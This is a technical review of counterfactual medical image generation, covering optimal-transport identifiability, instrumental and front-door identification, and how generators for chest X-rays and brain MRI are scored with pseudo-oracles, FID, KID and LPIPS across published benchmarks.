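Bell-shaped data make this easy to calculate. Let the measurements have covariance matrix S with the disease and S* without it, with averages of zero in both groups. If the prior consists of independent standard bell curves, the optimal mechanisms are S^(1/2) and S*^(1/2), and the counterfactual map is

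x′ = S*^(1/2) S^(−1/2) x.

If the prior has covariance S instead, the optimal mechanism for sick patients leaves the noise unchanged, so the counterfactual map is the optimal map directly from the sick group to the healthy group. The two maps agree only if S and S* commute.

De Lara and Ganassali compare these two kinds of map with a third, the triangular map, which takes the measurements in a fixed order. It matches the first by rank, then the second by rank among patients with the same value of the first, and so on. All three are natural extensions of rank matching and agree in one dimension.

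The table applies them to an invented patient. Among the sick, heart width and lung height are independent, with variances of 1 and 4. Among the healthy, each has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4. The patient has a heart of average width and lungs 2 units taller than average.

| Method | Heart width without the disease | Lung height without the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal mechanisms, independent standard prior | 1.00 | 2.00 |
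| Optimal mechanisms, prior with the sick group's covariance | 1.32 | 2.14 |
| Triangular map, heart first | 0.00 | 1.34 |
| Triangular map, lungs first | 1.79 | 2.24 |

All four methods reproduce both groups exactly. The triangular map makes sense for variables that cause one another in a known order, such as brain volume and ventricular volume, but pixels have no such order.

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* acknowledges that the prior introduces an ambiguity, but argues that the prior may as well be uniform because an invertible function can turn any suitable prior into any other. Transforming the noise this way leaves counterfactuals unchanged if the mechanism is adjusted to match. However, the adjusted mechanism is usually not the optimal one for the new prior, because composing optimal maps does not generally give an optimal map. A researcher who changes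 the prior and then trains a new optimal flow will therefore usually get different counterfactuals.

The scale of the measurements also matters, because it affects the distances that the method minimises. Measuring lung height in centimetres instead of millimetres, without rescaling heart width, can change the first two rows of the table by more than the unit conversion accounts for. For scans, taking the logarithm of the pixel values or running the flow in a compressed space could have a similar effect.

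If the prior and the scale are fixed and every mechanism must be the gradient of a convex function, exactly one mechanism fits each group of scans. All models that satisfy these conditions and fit the data therefore give the same counterfactuals, which is what identifiability requires. This holds whether or not T* is monotone. However, the counterfactuals match the patient's true ones only if the body's own mechanism also satisfies the conditions, perhaps after relabelling the noise in the same way for all parents.

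The choice matters less when an intervention has a similar effect on everyone. De Lara and Ganassali show that in linear models with additive noise, changing a parent shifts every patient's measurements by the same amount. Every method in the table would then give the same answer. The disease in the ventricle example has such an effect, but an effusion does not.

Mapping one group directly to another, without a shared prior, causes a further problem when a parent has more than two values. If a user ages a patient's scan from 50 to 60 and then to 70, the result should match a single change from 50 to 70. A structural causal model ensures this by keeping the same noise throughout. De Lara and Ganassali show that direct optimal maps generally lack this consistency, so using a separate one for each pair of ages may not correspond to any structural causal model.

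### Ellipses and chest X-rays

The paper that introduced the optimal-transport theorem tested its method on the ellipse problem, with the angle made independent of the noise so that the model was Markovian. The earlier flow of Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues had an average error of 607% in this setting. The new flow, with 50 steps, had an error of 0.76%.

A plain continuous-time flow trained with random pairs already had an error of 2.30%, so most of that improvement did not come from optimal transport. Batches with mixed parents raised the error to 47%, even though that flow still recovered the original points well when nothing changed. Optimal transport had a larger absolute advantage when the noise formed several separate clusters, with an error of 2.03% compared with 7.69% for the plain flow.

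The test also suits the method. The points follow the equations

x₁ = u₁ × (2 + sin pa) and x₂ = u₂ × (2 + cos pa),

so changing the angle only stretches or shrinks each coordinate by a positive factor. This mechanism is itself the gradient of a convex function. If a flow starts from the true distribution of u, the optimal map is exactly the right mechanism. From a different prior it generally would not be, because u₁ and u₂ are correlated. The low error therefore shows that the method can find the truth when the truth obeys its rules.

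The authors then trained flows on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays, with age, sex, race and effusion as the parents. They changed one attribute at a time and used separate networks to predict that attribute from the new X-rays. The table compares three ways of pairing noise with scans. It gives the AUC as a percentage for sex, race and effusion (higher is better) and the average error in years for age (lower is better).

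| Attribute set | Real X-rays | Random pairs | Optimal pairs, mixed parents | Optimal pairs, shared parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 99.63 | 99.58 | 99.42 | 99.45 |
| Race | 95.34 | 93.09 | 88.03 | 95.29 |
| Age | 6.20 | 6.86 | 7.72 | 7.03 |
| Effusion | 94.41 | 92.95 | 88.35 | 92.13 |

Sharing parents within a batch clearly helped with race and effusion. But the plain flow, with random pairs, did better than optimal pairing on every attribute except race. The paper suggests that the model may have missed a common cause, or that batches of 64 X-rays were too small to approximate the optimal map. The second explanation is plausible, since 64 points are very few in a 36,864-dimensional space.

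Neither flow's score measures whether its counterfactuals are right for individual patients. A flow that reproduced every group's X-rays perfectly would score well even if it gave each patient someone else's healthy X-ray. The paper warns that such scores do not establish identifiability.

### Instruments and mediators

Two other arrangements can help when an unrecorded factor influences both the parents and the scan. The first uses an instrumental variable, which affects the parents, is independent of the scan's noise, and affects the scan only through the parents. For example, the instrument could be a hospital's random offer to each patient of an appointment on one of two scanners, even if some patients end up using the other scanner.

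Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that an instrument identifies the counterfactual of a single measurement that rises with the noise. The parents must take a limited number of values, and the instrument must take at least as many and influence the parents strongly. They tested this on simulated video streaming by predicting the connection speed a viewer would have had at a different video quality. Their mean squared error was 10% of that of a standard simulator, which assumes that video quality does not affect speed. That figure was 4% when the choices of quality were fully randomised.

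The optimal-transport paper extends the result to images by replacing "increasing" with "monotone" in the sense of Brenier's theorem. Its short proof leaves a gap. Brenier's theorem starts from the distribution of scans under an intervention, but the observed scans do not show that distribution directly when an unrecorded factor is present. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) applies the theorem at an earlier step, from the instrument to the parents. This avoids the problem because the instrument is independent of the noise at that step.

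The second arrangement, the front-door criterion, uses a recorded mediator that carries the parent's whole effect on the scan. Suppose unrecorded frailty affects both who receives a drug and how dense the bones look on an X-ray. If the drug changes the X-ray only by reducing the amount of fluid, and frailty affects that amount only through the drug, measuring the fluid could make the counterfactual identifiable. The optimal-transport paper proves this for invertible mechanisms, provided the distribution of the noise varies enough with the parent. Optimal transport is not necessary here, and it reduced the error only from 1.67% to 1.35% on a front-door version of the ellipse problem. For scans, the requirement that is harder to meet is that a few recorded numbers carry the whole effect.

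### Does disease preserve rank?

Disease can change the order of patients even on a single measurement. Suppose two patients have effusions. The first has a large effusion that compresses a healthy right lung to 1.0 litres. The second has a small effusion and a lung shrunk by scarring, which holds 1.3 litres. Without the fluid, the first patient's lung might hold 2.4 litres and the second's only 1.5. Rank matching would wrongly give the first patient the smaller lung.

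It fails because lung volume depends on both the amount of fluid and the size the lung would otherwise have, and neither is recorded. Recording the amount of fluid, rather than only whether there is an effusion, would solve the problem in this example.

An X-ray shows roughly how much fluid there is, so a model of the whole image has more information to use. But invertibility then causes a different problem. If two patients differ only in how much fluid the disease gave them, their X-rays without an effusion should be identical. An invertible mechanism must turn different noise into different images, so some trace of the amount of fluid would remain in the healthy X-rays. Conversely, a normal X-ray does not show how large an effusion the patient would have developed, so adding one should give a range of images, but an invertible mechanism gives only one.

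Neither ordinary scans nor randomised trials can show whether rank is preserved. An increasing map exists between any two continuous distributions of a single measurement, and an optimal map exists between any two suitable distributions of images, so some mechanism of the required kind will fit the scans whatever they look like. De Lara and Ganassali conclude that judgements about counterfactuals rest on "conviction, on choices", and note that Dawid, in 2000, considered counterfactual reasoning unscientific for this reason.

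The backdoor assumptions are easier to test. In the clinic example, they require a single map to turn sick patients into healthy ones at all three clinics. If no map fits all three, at least one assumption is wrong.

Pairs of scans from the same patients can also provide evidence. With pairs from two scanners, researchers could check whether the differences between people keep their direction, as a monotone map requires. For effusions, they could compare patients' ranks in lung volume on X-rays taken before and after an effusion developed. Time and other changes would also alter the ranks, so they would need a comparison group with two X-rays equally far apart who stayed free of fluid. If the ranks changed much more in the patients with effusions, that would be evidence against rank preservation.

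## How counterfactual scans are scored without a true answer

Researchers rarely have a pair of scans that would show whether a counterfactual is right, so they check instead whether a generator behaves as any causal model must. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, turned three mathematical properties of causal models into scores. Write C(x, pa, pa′) for the scan that a generator returns when it receives the scan x, the actual parents pa and the new parents pa′. An ideal generator satisfies three equations:

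- Composition: C(x, pa, pa) = x. If nothing changes, the original scan comes back.
- Reversibility: C(C(x, pa, pa′), pa′, pa) = x. If someone makes a change and then undoes it, the original scan comes back.
- Effectiveness: Pa(C(x, pa, pa′)) = pa′, where Pa is an oracle that reads the true parents off any scan. The new scan shows the requested values.

The scores measure how far a real generator falls short of each equation:

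composition = d(x, Cᵐ(x, pa, pa))

reversibility = d(x, Rᵐ(x))

effectiveness for parent k = dₖ(P̂aₖ(C(x, pa, pa′)), pa′ₖ)

Here d is a distance between two images, R is one round trip from pa to pa′ and back, and m is the number of repetitions. No true oracle exists, so P̂aₖ is a pseudo-oracle, usually a network trained on real scans to predict parent k. The function dₖ compares the pseudo-oracle's prediction with the requested value, using accuracy for a category such as sex and absolute error for a number such as age. For this score, Monteiro and colleagues change one parent at a time and hold the others fixed.

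Passing an image through a model repeatedly, with nothing changed, reveals faults that are hard to see after one pass. On coloured handwritten digits, one autoencoder's images were at a distance of 5.98 from the originals after one pass and 17.36 after ten. Without its encoder, the same autoencoder drew a random image with the right digit and colour, and the distance was 19.04. After ten passes, the full model had therefore lost almost everything particular to the original image.

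### Two distances between images

The L1 distance is the average absolute difference in brightness between matching pixels. It gives every pixel the same weight, so a small but important error hardly affects it. Suppose a generator erases a lung nodule from an X-ray of 192 by 192 pixels. The nodule covers 10 by 10 pixels, each 60 units brighter than its surroundings, so the L1 distance is 100 × 60 / 36,864 ≈ 0.16. Brightening the whole X-ray by 3 units, which would not affect a diagnosis, gives a distance of 3.

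LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in each image, can rank models differently from L1. Melistas and colleagues tested three models on portraits, including a plain autoencoder, a hierarchical autoencoder, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator is trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. By L1, the GAN's reconstructions were closest to the originals, at 115, compared with 128 and 129 for the autoencoders. By LPIPS, the hierarchical autoencoder's were much closer, at 0.063, compared with about 0.29 for the other two models. The LPIPS result matched what the researchers saw in the images. On scans, however, LPIPS may miss the faint textures that matter in an X-ray, because its network normally learned from everyday photographs.

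### Unchanged scans and random scans

A program that returns every image unchanged gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. Monteiro and colleagues included one in their test, and when they requested a different digit, its output showed that digit 10.5% of the time, about what chance would give with ten digits. The autoencoder without its encoder produced the requested digit in 97.1% of its images, but those images were unrelated to the originals.

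Trained generators can drift towards the first fault. Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024), in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, point out that a model trained only to rebuild its input can ignore the parents, because its training never includes a changed image. Something similar may have happened in Xing and colleagues' chest X-ray comparison. When age was changed and then changed back, the hierarchical autoencoder returned the original X-ray with an LPIPS of 0.000, but it also had the largest error in the requested age of the four methods. A model that hardly responds to age would produce this pattern. The zero should still be interpreted cautiously, because this would not explain why the same model altered X-rays by 0.045 when nothing was changed.

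Reversibility also assumes that the true mechanism is invertible, which may be false. A correct X-ray with the effusion removed may not show how much fluid there was, so a generator that restores the exact amount may score well only because it left a trace of the fluid in the image. Melistas and colleagues excluded reversibility from their benchmark because some interventions cannot be undone.

The composition score has a similar problem with diffusion models that use guidance to strengthen the influence of the new parents. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits the score as ill-defined for such models. A reconstruction made without guidance tests only ordinary decoding, whereas the counterfactuals are made with guidance.

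### Errors in the pseudo-oracle

A pseudo-oracle makes mistakes on real scans too, so a generator's score should be compared with the pseudo-oracle's accuracy on real scans. *Imagining Alternatives* (2025), a paper on generating three-dimensional brain scans from text, reports how accurate its classifiers were on real scans not used in training. They were 96.5% accurate at telling a low from a high burden of multiple sclerosis lesions, but 83.3% accurate at telling Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition. A perfect generator should therefore score about 83% on the second task. A score of 95% would suggest that the generator exaggerates the disease compared with how it appears in real patients.

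Bias in the training scans causes a less visible error. If most patients with an effusion in the training set were lying down for their X-rays, the pseudo-oracle may learn to recognise the view instead of the fluid. A generator that leaves the fluid in place but makes the X-ray look like one of a standing patient would then score well for removing effusions.

Monteiro and colleagues measured this kind of bias on digits whose colour depended on the digit in 99% of the training images. A pseudo-oracle trained on those images recognised 90.7% of digits in unbiased test images, compared with 99.2% for one trained on unbiased data. Resampling the training images so that colour no longer depended on the digit raised the figure from 90.7% to 96.7%, but resampling works only if every combination of attributes occurs somewhere in the data. The biased pseudo-oracles still ranked the generators in nearly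 the same order as the unbiased ones, which gives some support for using them to compare models, though not for trusting the scores themselves.

The score becomes circular if a similar predictor helped to train the generator. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues added a fine-tuning stage to their hierarchical autoencoder in which a predictor estimates the attributes of each counterfactual, and training adjusts the generator until the estimates match the request. Effectiveness on brain MRI scans improved significantly. Melistas and colleagues needed the same stage for portraits, where the model otherwise ignored changed attributes, and they too measured the result with attribute classifiers.

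Some of that improvement is probably genuine, but a similar classifier cannot measure how much. Changes that raise a classifier's confidence need not look like disease. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, note that following an ordinary classifier's gradients often produces changes that fool the classifier but that people cannot see. When they used such a classifier to steer a diffusion model towards diabetic eye disease, the lesions in the new images were hardly noticeable. They got clear lesions only by adding a second classifier trained to resist such changes.

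### Realism and minimality

Realism concerns a whole set of images. The usual score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), passes the real and the generated images through a network that turns each one into a list of features. It then fits a bell curve to each set of lists, with averages m and m* and covariance matrices S and S*, and computes

FID = ‖m − m*‖² + Tr(S + S* − 2(S S*)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature averages 10 in real scans and 11 in generated ones, with standard deviations of 2 and 3, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

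The kernel inception distance (KID) uses the same kind of features as the Fréchet inception distance (FID) but doesn't fit a bell curve to them. It compares how similar images are across the two sets with how similar they are within each set. With few images, FID tends to be too high, while the KID estimate is right on average.

Neither number means much alone. *Falcon* (2026), which edits X-rays within marked regions, reports a baseline FID of 4.08 between two sets of real X-rays. The FID was 6.72 between real and edited X-rays, and 32.74 when the marked region was just blanked out. FID also depends on the network that supplies the features. Published FIDs for hierarchical autoencoders on brain scans from the same Alzheimer's study include 74.7 and 0.026, but the first comes from two-dimensional slices and the second from whole brains and a network trained on medical scans.

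Unchanged scans also get a perfect realism score, even though correct counterfactuals may not. In the ventricle example, removing the disease from everyone should lower the average volume from 35.6 to 34 millilitres, so the correct counterfactuals would differ as a set from the real scans. A fairer comparison would use real scans of people with the same age and disease status as the counterfactuals.

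Minimality means changing only what the intervention affects. The simplest measure is the distance from the original, but scans that have hardly changed again score well. Melistas and colleagues use a more elaborate score, counterfactual latent divergence, which compares distances between compressed versions of the images. A good counterfactual should be some distance from images with the old attribute value, but closer to the original than other real images with the new value are. On brain scans, their three models scored almost the same (0.347, 0.352 and 0.353), although they differed greatly on every other measure.

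### Why perfect scores do not identify the counterfactual

Galles and Pearl proved in 1998 that composition, reversibility and effectiveness hold in every causal model, and Halpern proved the same year that no further axioms are needed. Testing these axioms can therefore show that a generator matches no causal model, but it cannot distinguish the right causal model from the wrong ones. In the rotation example, model B is a valid causal model, but its counterfactuals differ from model A's for each patient.

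| Generator | Composition | Reversibility | Effectiveness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the scan unchanged | Perfect | Perfect | Fails | Perfect |
| Draws a new scan with the requested attributes | Fails | Fails | Perfect | Perfect |
| Model A from the rotation example | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect |
| Model B from the rotation example | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect |

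Monteiro and colleagues accept this limit. They present their scores as a measure of soundness for models whose counterfactuals are generally not identifiable.

### Two benchmarks

The 2024 benchmark of Melistas and colleagues was the first to compare several families of causal image models on common data and scores. The data were digits, portraits and slices of brain MRI scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). The benchmark did not include diffusion models or flows for the images. The hierarchical autoencoder did best in most comparisons but failed on portraits of 256 by 256 pixels. In tests that changed the ventricular volume in the brain slices, its error was 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the plain autoencoder and 0.22 for the GAN. In the images shown, the plain autoencoder left the ventricles as they were, and the GAN enlarged them when it should have shrunk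 them.

In *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) generated whole brains rather than slices. They trained six generators, three based on autoencoders and three on GANs, on scans from ADNI, which supplied 4,578 scans of 1,511 people aged 55 to 96. The parents were the volumes of the ventricles and six brain regions. The segmentation program SynthSeg served as the pseudo-oracle by measuring those volumes in the generated scans. The authors also tested the generators on unfamiliar data, using 582 scans from NCANDA, a study of people aged 12 to 28.

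The table shows some of the scores on which the models differed. Lower is better for every score, and the volume errors are on a scale from −1 to 1. VAE-GLM is an autoencoder that uses a linear statistical model to separate the effects of the parents, and HA-GAN is a hierarchical GAN.

| Model | L1, one pass with nothing changed | L1, ten passes | FID | Ventricle error, ADNI | Ventricle error, NCANDA |
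|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.115 | 0.143 | 9.086 | 0.028 | 0.488 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| VAE-GLM | 0.030 | 0.097 | 0.311 | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| GAN | 0.245 | 0.409 | 70.853 | 0.189 | 0.140 |
| GAN, fine-tuned | 0.435 | 0.596 | 51.868 | 0.198 | 0.116 |
| HA-GAN | 0.175 | 0.175 | 8.147 | 0.112 | 0.443 |

The plain autoencoder scored highest for effectiveness on ADNI for all seven volumes, even though its scans were too blurred to show fine anatomy. On the younger brains, its ventricle error was seventeen times as high, while the hierarchical autoencoder's stayed the same. Choosing a model by effectiveness on ADNI alone would therefore have meant picking one that failed on other people's scans.

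All six models did poorly on minimality. When Sun and colleagues set the volume of one brain region, the volumes of others changed too, often by more than the error in the one they had set. For example, reducing the parietal lobe also enlarged the frontal lobe. They attribute this to the models' failure to separate the effects of the regions. Their causal graph may also contribute to the problem. It has arrows from each volume to the scan but none between volumes, although the regions of a brain share one skull and tend to shrink together with age. Some combinations of volumes used in the test may hardly occur in real brains.

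### Tests with a true answer

Researchers can compute the true counterfactual if they made the data themselves. Handwritten digits from Morpho-MNIST were the first such test, but they look nothing like scans. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues use simulated brain MRI scans instead in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*. Their program, SimBA, deforms a template brain to create an individual. It can produce the same individual with and without a planted effect, which in this paper is a deformation of one fold near the top of the right side of the brain.

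With both versions available, the authors can split a generator's error into two parts. Let z be the true change in the image, pixel by pixel, and let z̃ be the change that the generator made. Then

E = (z̃ · z) / ‖z‖² and A = √(‖z̃‖² − E²‖z‖²).

E is the fraction of the true change that the generator made, and A is the size of its other changes. Suppose the true change in a two-pixel image is (10, 0) and the generator's change is (9, 3). Then E = 90/100 = 0.9 and A = √(90 − 81) = 3.

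They simulated 2,002 people and tested the hierarchical autoencoder and MACAW, a normalising flow with the causal graph built in. A pseudo-oracle detected the planted effect in all of the true counterfactuals, 98.0% of MACAW's and 83.9% of the autoencoder's. But comparison with the true images showed that the autoencoder was better, since most of its E values were close to 1 and it altered less of the rest of the brain. The pseudo-oracle missed the effect in some images where E was almost exactly 1. It therefore ranked the two generators in the wrong order, despite making no mistakes on the true counterfactuals. The reassuring rankings that Monteiro and colleagues found on digits do not always hold for other images.

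In a related test, *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) adds simulated lesions, based on the outlines of real strokes, to real brain scans without large lesions. A generator then has to remove the lesions, and the original scan is the right answer. This comes closer to clinical images, but the test covers only the changes that the simulation includes, and a real stroke can also shrink the surrounding tissue and enlarge the ventricles over time.

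Success on simulated data shows that a generator can produce the right counterfactual when the true effect follows a simple rule. The planted effect in SimBA was confined to one region and unrelated to the rest of the person's anatomy, whereas Alzheimer's disease affects many regions, varies in severity and becomes more common with age. A good result for the planted effect is therefore weak evidence that the generator would correctly remove the effects of Alzheimer's disease from a scan. Failure is more informative, because a generator that cannot make one small, isolated change is unlikely to make a harder one.

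When the counterfactual is a change of scanner, scans of real people can provide something close to a true answer. *A Structural Causal Model for MR Images of Multiple Sclerosis* (2021) points out that harmonisation, the task of making scans from different machines comparable, is a counterfactual problem because it involves predicting how an image would look if another scanner had taken it. Volunteers known as travelling subjects are scanned on several machines within a short time. *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (2025) used such volunteers to test a method that translates scans from several machines to the style of a GE scanner. The study compared each translated scan with the volunteer's real GE scan, and the new method came significantly closer than the earlier ones on every measure.

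This is a stronger test than using a classifier to identify which scanner an image came from. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) reports that such a classifier attributed its scanner counterfactuals to the target scanner 94% of the time for chest X-rays and 77% of the time for mammograms. Those figures show that the images had acquired the target scanner's style, but not that a patient's own anatomy would have looked that way on it, which a real second scan can reveal.

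Travelling subjects are scarce because the scans are expensive and few people take part, according to the survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025). One of the larger tests, *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners* (2026), includes one dataset of 15 people with 126 scanning sessions in total and another of a single person scanned on many machines. Even a perfect translation would not match the second scan exactly, since the head never lies in quite the same position twice. Scanning the same person twice on one machine would show how much error to expect from this alone. Good results for scanners also do not carry over to disease, because a new scanner mainly changes contrast and texture, while a disease changes the anatomy.

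### What radiologists can judge

Doctors can judge whether a counterfactual scan looks real and shows the requested finding, but they can't compare it with the scan the patient would have had, because no one has that scan. Their ratings of realism also need real scans for comparison. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 counterfactual and 30 real mammograms without knowing which was which. Both kinds often received middling scores for realism. Without the real mammograms, the researchers might have blamed the generator for flaws already in the source images.

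Ilanchezian and colleagues showed six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers sets of three retinal images, two real and one generated, and asked them to pick out the generated one. The participants were right 36.3% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. They easily spotted images from an older method, which the ophthalmologists identified about 90% of the time. In a second test, five ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease and were right for 81% of real images and 78% of counterfactuals.

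The selection of images makes both results look better than they should. The researchers had already discarded counterfactuals that their classifier did not assign to the requested class. For the second test, they also used only images that more than five participants had judged to be real. That test included only 20 counterfactuals, too few to rule out a considerable difference in accuracy.

Readers are most useful when they also look for findings that nobody requested. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used a text-guided editor with no causal graph to add diseases to normal chest X-rays. Two readers judged 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic. For six of the eight requested conditions, they found the condition in 89% to 99% of cases. They also labelled each X-ray for the other conditions on the list. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the X-rays to which the editor had added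 oedema, which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes both. It also appeared in 35% to 50% of the X-rays for each of the other conditions, including hernias and lung masses. The realism ratings did not reveal these unrequested changes because an X-ray with an enlarged heart still looks real.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the edited X-rays still resembled the original patient. For comparison, they used real follow-up X-rays of people who had developed the condition within two years. They measured similarity using features from two image networks, CLIP and InceptionV3. The edited X-rays were closer to the originals than the real follow-ups were according to CLIP, but farther from them according to InceptionV3.

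## The trade-off between realism and obeying the intervention

A good counterfactual scan shows the requested change, keeps the patient's identity and looks real. Identity here means everything the change would not affect, such as the shape of the ribs or the patient's sex. The correct counterfactual meets all three aims, but current generators often achieve one by compromising another.

Xing and colleagues compared RadCF, their latent flow for chest X-rays, with three other generators on the NIH ChestX-ray14 collection. They added an effusion to each test X-ray that had none and removed it from the rest. The table shows how often a classifier found the requested effusion status and how well sex and age stayed the same. It also gives the LPIPS distance between the original X-ray and the image produced by undoing the change, and the KID, which measures realism. Lower is better in the last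 three columns.

| Generator | Effusion as requested | Sex unchanged | Age error (years) | Distance after undoing | KID × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 99.1% | 77.1% | 14.7 | 0.246 | 12.82 |
| Diffusion | 33.8% | 97.7% | 5.6 | 0.058 | 1.61 |
| Image-space flow | 49.7% | 97.7% | 5.8 | 0.034 | 1.24 |
| RadCF | 65.9% | 96.8% | 5.8 | 0.039 | 0.83 |

The hierarchical autoencoder almost always produced the requested effusion status, but its X-rays were by far the least realistic and the hardest to turn back into the originals. The patient's sex also appeared to change in almost a quarter of them. The diffusion model kept sex and age nearly intact, but only a third of its X-rays showed the requested status.

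RadCF did better than the diffusion model and the image-space flow at both producing realistic images and making the requested change, so its results do not fit a simple trade-off between the two.

### What a perfect generator would score

Even a perfect generator would score below 100% for effusion, because the classifiers make mistakes on real X-rays, where their AUC was 0.86 for back-to-front views and 0.81 for front-to-back views. They were right 99.1% of the time on the autoencoder's images, so its effusions must be easier for them to recognise than real ones.

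Xing and colleagues repeated the test with six outside classifiers, which detected between 68% and 88% of real effusions. Depending on the classifier, the effusion status flipped in 63% to 77% of the autoencoder's X-rays, 32% to 47% of RadCF's, 23% to 30% of the image-space flow's and 10% to 14% of the diffusion model's. The order of the four generators was the same with all six classifiers. The scores of RadCF and the autoencoder fell by similar amounts from the first test, so the drop doesn't show that the autoencoder had merely learned to fool one classifier.

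The realism score has a different bias, towards generators that change little, because Xing and colleagues compared the new X-rays with the real ones in the training set. About 12% of the patients in the collection have an effusion, so reversing everyone's status should produce a set in which about 88% do, which would differ from the training set even if every image were realistic. This bias may make the autoencoder look somewhat worse than it is, but it cannot explain why RadCF was more realistic than two generators that changed fewer X-rays.

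### The pattern differs between attributes

The same four generators also changed the view and the patient's sex and age. As before, "undone" means the LPIPS distance between the original image and the image produced by changing the attribute and then changing it back.

| Generator | View as requested | View undone | Sex as requested | Sex undone | Age error (years) | Age undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
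| Hierarchical autoencoder | 97.6% | 0.091 | 98.1% | 0.135 | 22.5 | 0.000 |
| Diffusion | 95.7% | 0.067 | 74.3% | 0.072 | 15.5 | 0.059 |
| Image-space flow | 98.4% | 0.048 | 81.8% | 0.037 | 15.2 | 0.036 |
| RadCF | 99.6% | 0.116 | 96.4% | 0.073 | 9.4 | 0.047 |

RadCF generated the most realistic images in this comparison, with the best KID for all four attributes. It was also the best at producing the requested view and age, and second to the autoencoder for sex and effusion.

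The clearer conflict is between making a change and being able to undo it. For every attribute, RadCF made the requested change more reliably than the image-space flow, and its changes were harder to undo. RadCF's encoder discards some detail, but this explains only part of the difference. The two models' distances from the original differed by 0.006 when nothing changed, compared with 0.068 after a change of view.

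The autoencoder's realism depended heavily on which attribute the researchers changed. Its KID was 12.82 for effusion but 0.74 for age, and it seems to have hardly responded to the change in age. The same network could produce realistic X-rays when it changed the patient very little, so its small size cannot be the only reason its effusion images were unrealistic.

### Why a generator can ignore the requested value

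Because ordinary training contains no altered scans, a network can learn to make real scans probable without learning what each parent does. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a conditional generator is free to settle on a solution in which

p(x | pa) = p(x),

so that the parents make no difference to the image.

An autoencoder can also hide the problem in its code. Take a pixel at the base of the lung that has a brightness of 170 with an effusion and 90 without one. Here are two decoders that predict it perfectly:

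- Decoder A: μ = 90 + 80 × effusion.
- Decoder B: μ = 90 + 80 × z, where the encoder sets z to 1 if it sees fluid and to 0 if it does not.

For a patient with an effusion, both decoders return 170. If a user then sets effusion to 0 and keeps z fixed, decoder A returns 90, but decoder B still returns 170.

The penalty on the code discourages decoder B, because its z carries information that the parents already supply. But the penalty is small. If 12% of patients have an effusion, recording whether a patient has one takes about half a bit on average. The rest of the training loss covers all 65,536 pixels of a 256 by 256 X-ray, so a slight improvement elsewhere in the image can outweigh the penalty.

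De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues call this failure ignored counterfactual conditioning. How badly a model fails depends on its settings. Xing and colleagues tested two versions of the hierarchical autoencoder that had only ordinary training. According to the six outside classifiers, the version labelled "40 steps" flipped the effusion in 1% to 2% of X-rays, and the version labelled "20 steps" in 26% to 44%.

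### Fine-tuning against a predictor

Counterfactual fine-tuning, the second stage of training that De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues added to correct this, does make the generator practise changes.

1. Train the generator on real scans in the usual way. Also train a predictor qₖ for each parent k, which estimates that parent from a scan.
2. Freeze the predictors and the mechanisms for all the other variables, leaving only the image mechanism free to change.
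3. Draw a new value pa′ₖ for a parent at random from its overall distribution, and generate the counterfactual scan x′.
4. Adjust the image mechanism so that the predictor gives a higher probability to pa′ₖ when it receives x′.

The justification comes from information theory. If the generator responds to the new value, the new scan must contain information about that value. Mutual information, I, measures how much, and it is zero if the scan does not depend on the value at all. Nobody can compute it directly for scans, but a predictor provides a lower bound:

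I(pa′ₖ; x′) ≥ E[log qₖ(pa′ₖ | x′)] + H(pa′ₖ)

The last term, H, is the entropy of the values drawn in step 3, which does not depend on the generator. Raising the first term therefore raises the bound. The loss for the second stage is the negative of that term, added up over the parents:

L = −Σₖ E[log qₖ(pa′ₖ | x′)]

For example, if the new value is "no effusion" and the predictor gives it a probability of 20%, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If the generator removes enough fluid to raise the probability to 90%, the loss falls to 0.11.

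Training on this loss alone could ruin the generator's fit to real scans, so the authors add a constraint. Let F be the loss from the first stage, which includes both the reconstruction error and the penalty on the code, and let c be its average at the end of that stage. The full problem is to minimise L while keeping F ≤ c. The authors solve it by training on

L + λ(F − c),

where the weight λ rises whenever F exceeds c.

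The next table shows the effect on brain MRI scans from UK Biobank and chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Each row compares the requested value of an attribute with the value the predictor estimates from the new image.

| Data | Attribute set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | Sex (AUC) | 0.819 | 0.991 |
| UK Biobank | Brain volume (error in ml) | 64.1 | 25.5 |
| UK Biobank | Ventricle volume (error in ml) | 3.94 | 1.83 |
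| UK Biobank | Age (error in years) | 4.93 | 4.94 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Effusion (AUC) | 0.724 | 0.982 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Race (AUC) | 0.584 | 0.867 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Age (error in years) | 10.1 | 6.6 |

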